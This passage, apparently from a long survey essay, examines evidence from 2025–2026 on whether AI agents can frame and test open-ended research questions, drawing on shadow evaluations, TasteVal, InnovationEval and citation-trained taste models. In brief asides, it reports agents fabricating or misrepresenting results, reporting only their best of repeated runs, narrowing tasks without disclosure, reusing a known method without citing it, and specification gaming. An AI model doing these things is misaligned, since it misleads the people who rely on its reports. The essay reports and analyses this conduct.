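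Li and colleagues also report a score for "solution framing", which depends only on how early and how high an agent's results rise. It measures how quickly an agent finds a good approach to a problem somebody else has set, not how well it frames research questions. The models scored 0.47 to 0.61 on solution framing and 0.88 to 0.97 on execution, but the two scores measure different things, so the gap does not show that framing is the weaker skill.

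Newer models do very well when the problem and the measure of success are both fixed. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) describes 48 tasks, each made by deleting a published paper's contribution from its released code. The agent has to do better than the deleted code on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 12 agents, succeeded in 58% of its runs. This is impressive engineering, but the original researchers also had to discover that this part of the program was worth improving.

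### Shadow evaluations

Agents had already beaten experts on several tasks with a fixed score, such as using a weak model to train a stronger one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wanted a test without such a score and did not trust peer review to provide that test.

Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. The organisers find a strong paper that its authors have finished but not yet made public. The authors state their research question without hinting at promising approaches, and an agent tries to answer it. The authors grade the agent's paper as conference referees would. The agent cannot find the answer online or recall it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question. The gene-transfer test of Google's co-scientist also relied on an unpublished answer, but the co-scientist only had to propose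 a hypothesis, whereas an agent in a shadow evaluation must complete a whole study.

Kirgis and colleagues ran two projects, both based on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about a language model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour. Extra training can make a model more cheerful or more cautious by changing its weights, the numbers it has learned. The agent had to find out whether these weight changes could be used as separate controls and combined, and whether they affected behaviour that the agent had not trained directly.

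The second question concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital might use one on patient records, and the model's accuracy could fall unnoticed as the mix of patients changed. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, and to show why this kind of model made the alarm possible.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credit, full web access and six days, including a one-day extension.

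The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline, and asked for a more readable draft. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The grades were nevertheless poor:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
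|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

### Good hypotheses, weak tests

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble started when the agents tested them.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It used real data sets, but until the final experiments it made the changes in them artificially. The agent concluded from the six failures that the model's internal workings offered no useful warning signal. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried do not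 work, but the agent had tried only a handful and presented its result as true of all signals.

The agent also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen thought this was either an existing method or a fraction of another one. The alarm's AUROC was 0.76 for artificial changes but only 0.60 for real ones. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

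The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. The first method gave some positive results, and after five hours the agent dropped the other two. It also aimed to show that a trained trait would carry over to untrained behaviour, which was perhaps the most interesting part of the question. An early test found no effect, and the agent gave up that aim within the first ten hours.

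David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded this paper, pointed out that there were few training texts and that the agent or the model itself had written them. Effects of this kind are hard to produce even with good data, so a failure with poor data is only weak evidence against them. He also thought the choice of five traits looked arbitrary and objected to how the agent measured them. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

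An experiment that is too small can miss a real effect. Suppose that in the wrong-labels example, human mistakes lower a classifier's accuracy by two percentage points more than random ones do. Two networks, both about 90% accurate, each label 200 new pictures. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 3 points, so at the usual significance threshold the experiment would detect the effect only about one time in ten. With 20,000 pictures, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the effect is hard to miss. A researcher who found no effect with 200 pictures would therefore have almost no reason to give up on the hypothesis.

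Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it after a weak test, and then did the same with the next. This leads almost automatically to a dull paper. Africa noted during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents received plenty of criticism. Each could call on outside AI reviewing tools and a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer agents never recommended acceptance.

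The reviewers also caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. The TabPFN reviewer wrote that failing with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The Personas reviewer complained that the agent had picked traits unusually easy to separate.

The agents responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats and running more checks on the same design. Nguyen praised the result for its honesty about its limitations, but Africa found his paper so heavily hedged that he could hardly tell what the agent had done. Caveats can make a weak study honest, but answering the question would have needed better data or a different approach. The agents could have handed the problem to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

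The agents had enough money left to start again. The two runs used $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also gave too much importance to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Even the stricter reviewers mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

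In other respects the agents criticised their own work well. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget and reported that the result overturned its main claim. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or distorted its experiments to reach a better conclusion. In MLR-Bench the year before, most papers had reported results from made-up or placeholder data. However, the agents kept their original projects even when evidence led them to revise their claims.

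The instructions may have encouraged this. Each agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing, so a negative result was one way to complete the task. That could explain why the agents wrote such papers, but not why they settled on them with so much time and money left.

### A second model, and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues worried that OpenClaw might have held the agents back, so they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Unlike the earlier agents, which stopped too early, this one spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and began to scale up a promising one only when most of the money was gone. It did find a data set with real changes in it, which was a clear improvement. But its experiments were again too small, it again reported a negative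 finding, and its AI reviewer rejected the drafts, so stopping too early does not fully explain the poor results.

The evidence still comes from only two papers, both experimental studies in machine learning. The graders knew that an agent had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Africa wrote, in a comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, which was to create a space where people could search for new personas. The question given to the agent did not state that purpose. A grader who has spent months on a problem can spot a weak argument quickly, but may also undervalue a different approach.

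I doubt blind reviewers would have accepted either paper, though. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and the main objections were to specific data choices and inferences.

The comparison with people is less clear. Nobody gave a human team the same six days, and the original researchers worked for months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave the agents only one question from each paper and that the first two agents left much of their budget unspent. They also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The study involved more than a hundred hours of log analysis, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and readers of the same logs disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their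 first conclusions.

### Choosing a question and breaking it into tests

The shadow evaluations show that agents failed to turn a given question into tests that could answer it. They do not show that agents choose bad questions, because people had chosen both. In the wrong-labels example, a researcher given the question must still find pictures with both mistaken and correct labels, match the number of mistakes, and decide how large a difference would matter. Someone can be good at this without having a sense of which questions are important, or the reverse.

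The two failures are easy to confuse because both can end in a narrow, unimportant paper. GPT-5.5's question about shogi in RQ-Bench was narrow from the start, and better experiments would not have made it important. The agents in the shadow evaluations started with broad questions and retreated from them, so better problem choice would not have helped.

The test by Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere also mostly concerns the second step. Scientists set the directions and conditions for 15 follow-up papers. Some directions were to improve on existing methods by a known measure. About half were more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, or where a plasma theory stops matching simulations and which of its assumptions fails first. For these, the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question.

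None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, even though the agents had seen the conditions in advance. Most failed on integrity, but some of the other faults resemble those in the shadow evaluations. According to Inc. Russia, agents narrowed the task without disclosing it in 21 cases. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and relaunched each agent up to five times unless it judged its work complete. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, still took a median of only 1.3 hours. More time alone was not enough, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours and did poorly.

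Requiring a paper to meet every condition is a severe standard. With 30 independent conditions and a 95% chance of meeting each, a paper would meet them all only 21% of the time. No human team wrote the same follow-ups, so we do not know how often people would pass. We also cannot be sure the automated judge is right, especially about scientific quality. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the judge on research direction in every case, but on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

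In mathematics, agents have broken given problems into parts extremely well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but did not prove the hypothesis. About ten thousand OpenAI agents then took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

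Claude reached its partial result by replacing a goal that proved too hard with a weaker one that mathematicians also cared about. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed to make this kind of change. But a proof either works or has a gap, and a computer can check each step once somebody has written it in a formal language. No similar program can detect that five hand-picked personality traits are a poor basis for a general claim. Both problems had also long been famous, so the models did not need to judge their importance.

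### A theme and a budget

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, the twelve-week experiment on the research platform alphaXiv, the 936 agents had more freedom. People in 35 laboratories picked the models, topics and budgets, but the agents read the literature and chose their own hypotheses. They ran experiments on computers, wrote 936 papers and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they criticised plans and reported failed experiments.

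Two LLM judges compared 202 of these papers with similar recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of 10:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the conclusions | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
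| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents lead by about two points on the first two measures, while people lead by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on novelty and significance. Another comparison shows a much larger difference in originality. According to Times Higher Education, 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new concept, compared with 89% of the human papers. This may partly reflect presentation, because people like to name their methods. A careful test of an old claim may also be valuable without introducing a new concept. Still, the organisers observed that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, which is consistent with the lower figure.

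LLM judges predict experts' views of novelty poorly, so the small human lead on that measure is weak evidence. The rigour scores may partly reflect thorough reporting rather than sound experiments.

Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, says that when important objections in the agents' reviews led to a rerun of the code and a check against the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. A reviewer had already raised a serious objection in each of these cases, so the figure does not mean that half of all the papers were wrong. If each case concerned a different paper, the 77 would make up about 8% of all the papers, though there may also have been errors that no reviewer suspected. Human research also contains many errors, and the agents found substantial ones in published papers. A fair comparison would rerun the code behind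 the human preprints in the same way.

This experiment comes closer than the shadow evaluations to testing problem choice, but does not isolate it. The agents could do only computational work within a fixed budget, and small variations on existing tests use little of it. They also preferred to cite papers from their own community, which may have drawn them towards the same topics. Soha adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, so people may have made some of the choices credited to agents.

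The wording of a theme can also strongly affect which questions an agent pursues. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system that starts from a research area set out in one or two sentences. In 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the questions that the agent considered and chose. Fujimura eventually settled on new technologies applied to societal problems. That area is broad, but it already suggests forming a question by taking a recent technology and finding somewhere to use it.

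All five of Fujimura's final runs produced a complete paper on a laptop, with no human research input after the start. AI reviewers who read only the papers rated them at or near workshop level. Fujimura reported every run, so we can at least rule out the unreported failures that made the conference acceptances of 2025 hard to interpret.

### Swarms without supplied ideas

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University think that agents can already do much more than these tests suggest. They gave swarms, or large groups of agents, a scope ranging from a narrow topic to a whole field, along with a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas, and a fresh agent reviewed every result.

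Within weeks, the swarms produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, confirmed some of the results. They had built several tools for supervising agents closely, but concluded that their own involvement had mostly slowed the agents down.

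They also object to drawing general conclusions from the shadow evaluations. They argue that a failure by Claude Opus 4.8 is evidence about that model at that time. Most of their own results came from the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Opus 4.8 scores 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

A better scaffold can also improve results without a new model. ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments, beat the published method on 86 of 107 machine-learning problems. Nine human reviewers judged a sample of its papers about as good as accepted conference papers.

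This is a strong argument against treating the results of July 2026 as permanent. But ScientistTwo's problems came with data sets and a program to score the results, so they are the kind of task agents already did well. Newer models have not removed the difficulty either. In the test by Lee and colleagues, none of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

The swarms chose their own directions, and the results may be very good, but the evidence so far mainly concerns correctness. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe much of the output as ordinary incremental research and estimate that they would need months to review it all. Correct results can also be unimportant. In an earlier project they cite, an AI system screened 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 candidate solutions that people graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful.

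If results become easy enough to produce, choosing the right question in advance may matter less. A laboratory could have many agents answer a thousand questions and keep the interesting answers. Someone would still have to recognise those answers, and at two hours each, reviewing all thousand would take one person a full working year. Agents could do some of this sorting, but they would need the judgement about importance that they seem to lack when choosing questions.

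Gusev and Bernal Neira have released the swarms' unedited output, which makes a better test possible. Specialists could take a random sample of the results, mix it with recent human work from the same fields, and rate each question's importance before looking at the answer.

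## 2025 to 2026: explanations of the weakness and attempts to remove it

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect newer models to overcome much of the weakness. Other researchers attribute it to how developers train language models. If they are right, a stronger model trained the same way would still choose and develop questions badly.

In March 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, drew on his own experience to argue for this view in *The Einstein AI model*. He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned. Wolf thinks language models have the same fault, and he predicted "a country of yes-men on servers". In his view, a breakthrough begins when somebody asks whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did about the sun and the earth. The hardest AI benchmarks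 don't test for this, because their questions are closed and have known answers.

Nearly all human researchers also fail to meet Wolf's standard, since by his own estimate such shifts happen once or twice a year. The experts who graded the shadow evaluations asked for much less.

In May 2026, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues made a more detailed case in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that agents are useful assistants but argue that larger models and better scaffolds will not turn them into independent natural scientists. A scaffold's critic, for example, can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found across more than 25,000 agent runs that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. This is a good reason not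 to rely on scaffolds, but it also suggests that a better model would help a great deal, which fits poorly with their claim about larger models.

### Answers that a program can check

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is hard to apply to proposing research ideas, because there is no correct answer to check against.

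Suppose training takes 100,000 attempts. If a program can check each attempt in a minute, checking them all takes about 70 days on one machine, and many machines can share the work. If each attempt is a research question that takes three months to investigate, the training takes 25,000 years of research, and it may take several more years to find out whether the answers mattered to anyone.

This explanation fits the record well. Agents have improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, which *AI as Normal Technology* also observes, and have done much worse on open-ended projects. The pattern doesn't prove the cause, since open-ended research is harder for people too. It also doesn't imply that the weakness is permanent, because somebody may find a faster alternative to waiting years.

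### Tuning towards what people expect

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it to produce the kinds of answers that human raters prefer in comparisons. Bisht and colleagues argue that this tuning pushes hypotheses towards the consensus, because raters favour familiar answers that fit their beliefs.

Bisht and colleagues tested 12 leading models from four companies on 102 papers in materials science and biology. Each model read a paper and proposed a new hypothesis to extend it, repeating the task ten times. On the materials papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, where 1 means identical. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, at 0.64. The researchers also calculated how many distinct hypotheses each set effectively contained, counting ten identical answers as one and ten unrelated answers as ten. For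 the materials papers, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and one answer from each of ten models contained only 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

A laboratory that consults several models therefore gets little extra variety. It is less clear that preference tuning causes this similarity. The models were all given the same paper and trained on much of the same literature, and ten scientists asked to extend one paper might also agree on the obvious next steps. Isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing the same models before and after it. Bao and colleagues also found that reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, although developers tune both kinds to people's preferences.

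Even if the explanation is right, it accounts for repetition better than for poor judgement, because a system with a hundred distinct questions would still have to choose among them.

### The failures that nobody publishes

Published papers usually present questions that worked out. They seldom record the questions their authors dropped, or how the authors decided whether a failed experiment was a dead end or a mistake. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on such papers cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

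The shadow evaluations are consistent with this. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after one weak test, as one might expect of a model trained on many conclusions and few accounts of persistence.

This gap should be easier to fill than the others, because agents leave complete logs. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register in which every AI system would enter its hypotheses before testing them, so that failures stay on record. However, a log shows that an agent gave up on an approach but not whether it was right to, so somebody would have to revisit some of the abandoned approaches to find out.

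Bisht and colleagues also worry that a model trained on the literature would dismiss results that contradict it. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. A language model might well have discarded the pattern as an error, as many crystallographers did even though they had learned from laboratories as well as from papers.

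### Problems with plenty of data

Bisht and colleagues' remaining explanation is that AI systems inherit problems that are easy to measure. The program MatterGen can generate candidate materials with almost any property a user specifies. Someone designing a solid-state battery must first decide whether the bottleneck is the material's ion conductivity, its stability where it touches other parts, or the difficulty of manufacturing it in bulk. Conductivity is the easiest of these to put into a program, so it tends to become the goal.

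Their main evidence is an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied. The reduction is small, and it concerns people who used AI tools but chose their own problems. Scientists in data-rich fields may also be more likely to adopt AI.

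### Leaving the question to the agent

Fujimura's experiments show more directly what agents choose. When the instructions set computer science as the field, the agents mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, seven of 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited the storage and computing available to that run, and the agent seems to have taken its topics from those limits.

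Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that the agent could study with open data. With the same model, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about societal problems, compared with none in each of the two previous runs. The topic of the chosen study changed from caching to monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. The added sentence may not fully explain the change, because the same revision also told the agent not to derive topics from its resource limits and named a different readership. Still, one line written by a person about the research area may shape the study more than the agent's next 12 hours of work.

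In the final version, the agent first writes three obvious questions. It then lists at least six recent technologies and looks for fields outside computer science where each makes a new kind of judgement possible. It uses these to write at least 12 more questions and checks them for known faults, such as an answer that follows from the definitions. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, criticises the best five. The agent decides which criticisms to accept, chooses a question and runs the study.

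The critic raised between 21 and 26 points in each of the five final runs, and the agent accepted about three-quarters of them at least in part. Some changes were substantial. In a study of Swiss farmland, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same computer-made map, which would have hidden errors in the map. After the criticism, it used farmers' declarations of their crops.

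The critic never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the agent was instructed not to adopt or reject a question based on the critic's rankings or new suggestions. The runs are therefore good evidence that a second model can improve the design of a study, but they hardly test whether it can improve the choice of question.

The agents' 77 candidate questions covered nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but four of the five chosen studies relied on the same recent type of data, numerical summaries of a year's satellite images. This looks like the preference for data-rich problems that Bisht and colleagues describe. However, Fujimura's procedure encouraged it by requiring a new technology, public outputs and public data to check against, and few resources meet all three conditions.

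Two AI reviewers gave the research questions average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. These scores are weak evidence because no human experts had rated the papers. But Fujimura agreed that the system was still weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is not settled in advance.

### Learning taste from citations

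If the weakness exists because nobody can quickly judge how good a research question is, one remedy is to train models on what researchers valued in the past. Bao and colleagues used scientists' ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, while Tong and colleagues used citations, which exist for millions of papers.

Tong and colleagues' first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicts which has more citations. They assembled 720,341 such pairs. During training, the model reasoned in writing before it chose. Citation counts gave each question of taste a verifiable answer, so the model could receive a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

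The table shows how often the larger of two Qwen3 models was right before and after this training. An answer counted only if the model gave it both times when shown the papers in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
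| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The training also helped on later papers and on other measures of success. Accuracy improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched for author and institution or for topic, so the model had learned more than which laboratories and subjects are popular.

However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, and its difference from Scientific Judge could easily be due to chance. If leading models can already predict citations this well, experts must find their questions narrow mainly for some other reason. Abstracts also report results, but a researcher choosing a question has to judge it before knowing the answer, which is much harder than recognising an important finding.

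Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. Thinker reads a paper and writes several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If there are five ideas, one that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75.

On 200 test papers, the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with a judge of any kind, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 points. On papers published after the training period, it added 12.5 points.

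Three language models judged these contests, and nobody carried out the ideas. In the Stanford execution study, machine-made ideas lost their advantage once people tested them, so a high win rate for untested ideas is weak evidence that they would lead to better research. Tong and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Training on citations may also give a system the wrong taste. A routine paper on a fashionable subject can get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected subject, and if many developers trained their systems this way, the systems would probably choose similar topics. Two later projects, *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) and *TIGER* (2026), target the taste of individual researchers instead, which might preserve more variety.

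### Choosing experiments within a set task

The best evidence that research taste is improving comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* defines taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but it tests only the last two. People set all eight tasks and decided how to score them. The tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

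Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from coding skill by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and the Researcher decided what to try next. Human experts worked through the same coding agent. Each model and human expert had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

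The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The best expert attempt at each task was picked from about three experts, not all 24, so a larger group would probably have set a higher standard. On the other hand, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, and Jaffe and Sherburn think the agents would do better with a similar budget.

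The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. These rates can differ because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. A model that is slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score in half the time and then improve very little. The trend is still firmer evidence of progress than the rising paper scores that Sakana AI reported, because it is based on measured results rather than an LLM judge's ratings.

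Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which lets researchers skip those that will predictably fail. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the runs. The best model's error was halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If predictions keep improving, the missing record of human failures may matter less than Bisht and colleagues fear.

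Four of the tasks also had a version that hid the scoring method. On these, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Such drops would be expected if the models depend on a clear score, but with only four tasks neither is statistically significant. The experts never tried the hidden version, and their results might have fallen as much.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

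Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to look for inventions, which they defined as solutions with at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature. It found none among 540 submissions by models, or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components and 20% followed an existing recipe. Forty hours on one processor may favour such work, so the lack of inventions is weak evidence of how models differ from people.

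### Reinventing a training method

In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of a language model's training and beat a strong existing method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

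GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, a figure that allows for how considerably its method slowed training. A generous assessment would give it 35%. Sol also seems to have got its gain by copying methods it already knew. Epoch AI put Fable 5's share at 2% and concluded that its technique had failed to improve performance. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results.

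The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included information about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result. Fable 5 also fell short of that result, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

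Knowing the answer should have removed the need for a good idea, so these failures show that carrying out research was still difficult in autumn 2026. Weak ideas alone therefore cannot explain the low scores of the first two models. The comparison also favours people, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Nobody knows how many research teams given the same task and 3,000 hours would have found anything as good.

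Wolf had proposed a similar test of how a model approaches a recent discovery it has never read about. But Wolf wanted to know whether the model would start asking the right questions, while Epoch AI gave the model the question.

In another case, agents thought of a good idea but did not pursue it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two models got most of their roughly 23% improvement from shortening the training schedule. Both had considered starting with smaller images, the idea that let Fable set a record, but neither tried it. Such systems need better judgement about their existing ideas more than they need new ones. Since Fable did try the idea, this judgement also seems to vary between models, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

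The clearest examples of deeper changes still come from human researchers. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts shallow improvements with Muon, a method from original human research in 2024 that cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

### Solving famous problems and finding new ones

In 2026 language models solved several mathematical problems that had resisted every known method, which they should have failed to do if they could only rearrange what they had read. One was the decades-old invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles it.

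An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. A rotation about a vertical axis, for example, moves most vectors but keeps horizontal vectors horizontal, so the horizontal plane is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone or the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. According to the same report, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

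People had posed the problem, but without instructions for building such an operator. Finding a construction like this usually means setting intermediate goals and giving up the ones that lead nowhere, which is a modest form of framing questions. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* makes a broader case for originality, citing GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several of Paul Erdős's problems. It compares training on verified rewards to evolution, in which variation and selection together produce something new.

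This comparison also shows that a system that has to find its own problem needs a way to judge which problems are interesting. A proof checker can select true theorems, but it can't tell trivial ones from profound ones. Lenat had the same difficulty with AM in 1976 and had to write rules for estimating which concepts were interesting. A system working on a famous problem doesn't need such rules, because mathematicians have already shown that they want the answer.

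Wolf had anticipated results of this kind. He wrote in 2025 that AI would soon produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and that this would not change his mind. He compared such proofs to a brilliant move in the board game Go, and said the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go itself. In mathematics, that might mean connecting unrelated fields and opening up a new area of research. He set this standard before the results arrived, so he did not change it in response to them. But his claim that models were mostly filling gaps between things people already knew has become much harder to defend.

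Bisht and colleagues leave mathematics out of their argument because a proof assistant can find an error within seconds. Making a new battery material can take months, and the result still needs interpretation. The mathematical successes therefore don't refute their case about the natural sciences, but they show that a model trained largely on existing work can produce something not found in that work, at least when its errors can be found quickly.

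## 2025 to 2026: what the weakness means for plans to automate alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than any human. There are few such researchers, and AI companies hope to hand much of the work to AI. In outline, people would first build AI systems about as good at alignment research as the best human experts and check that they are safe to use. Many copies of those systems would then work out how to make more capable systems safe.

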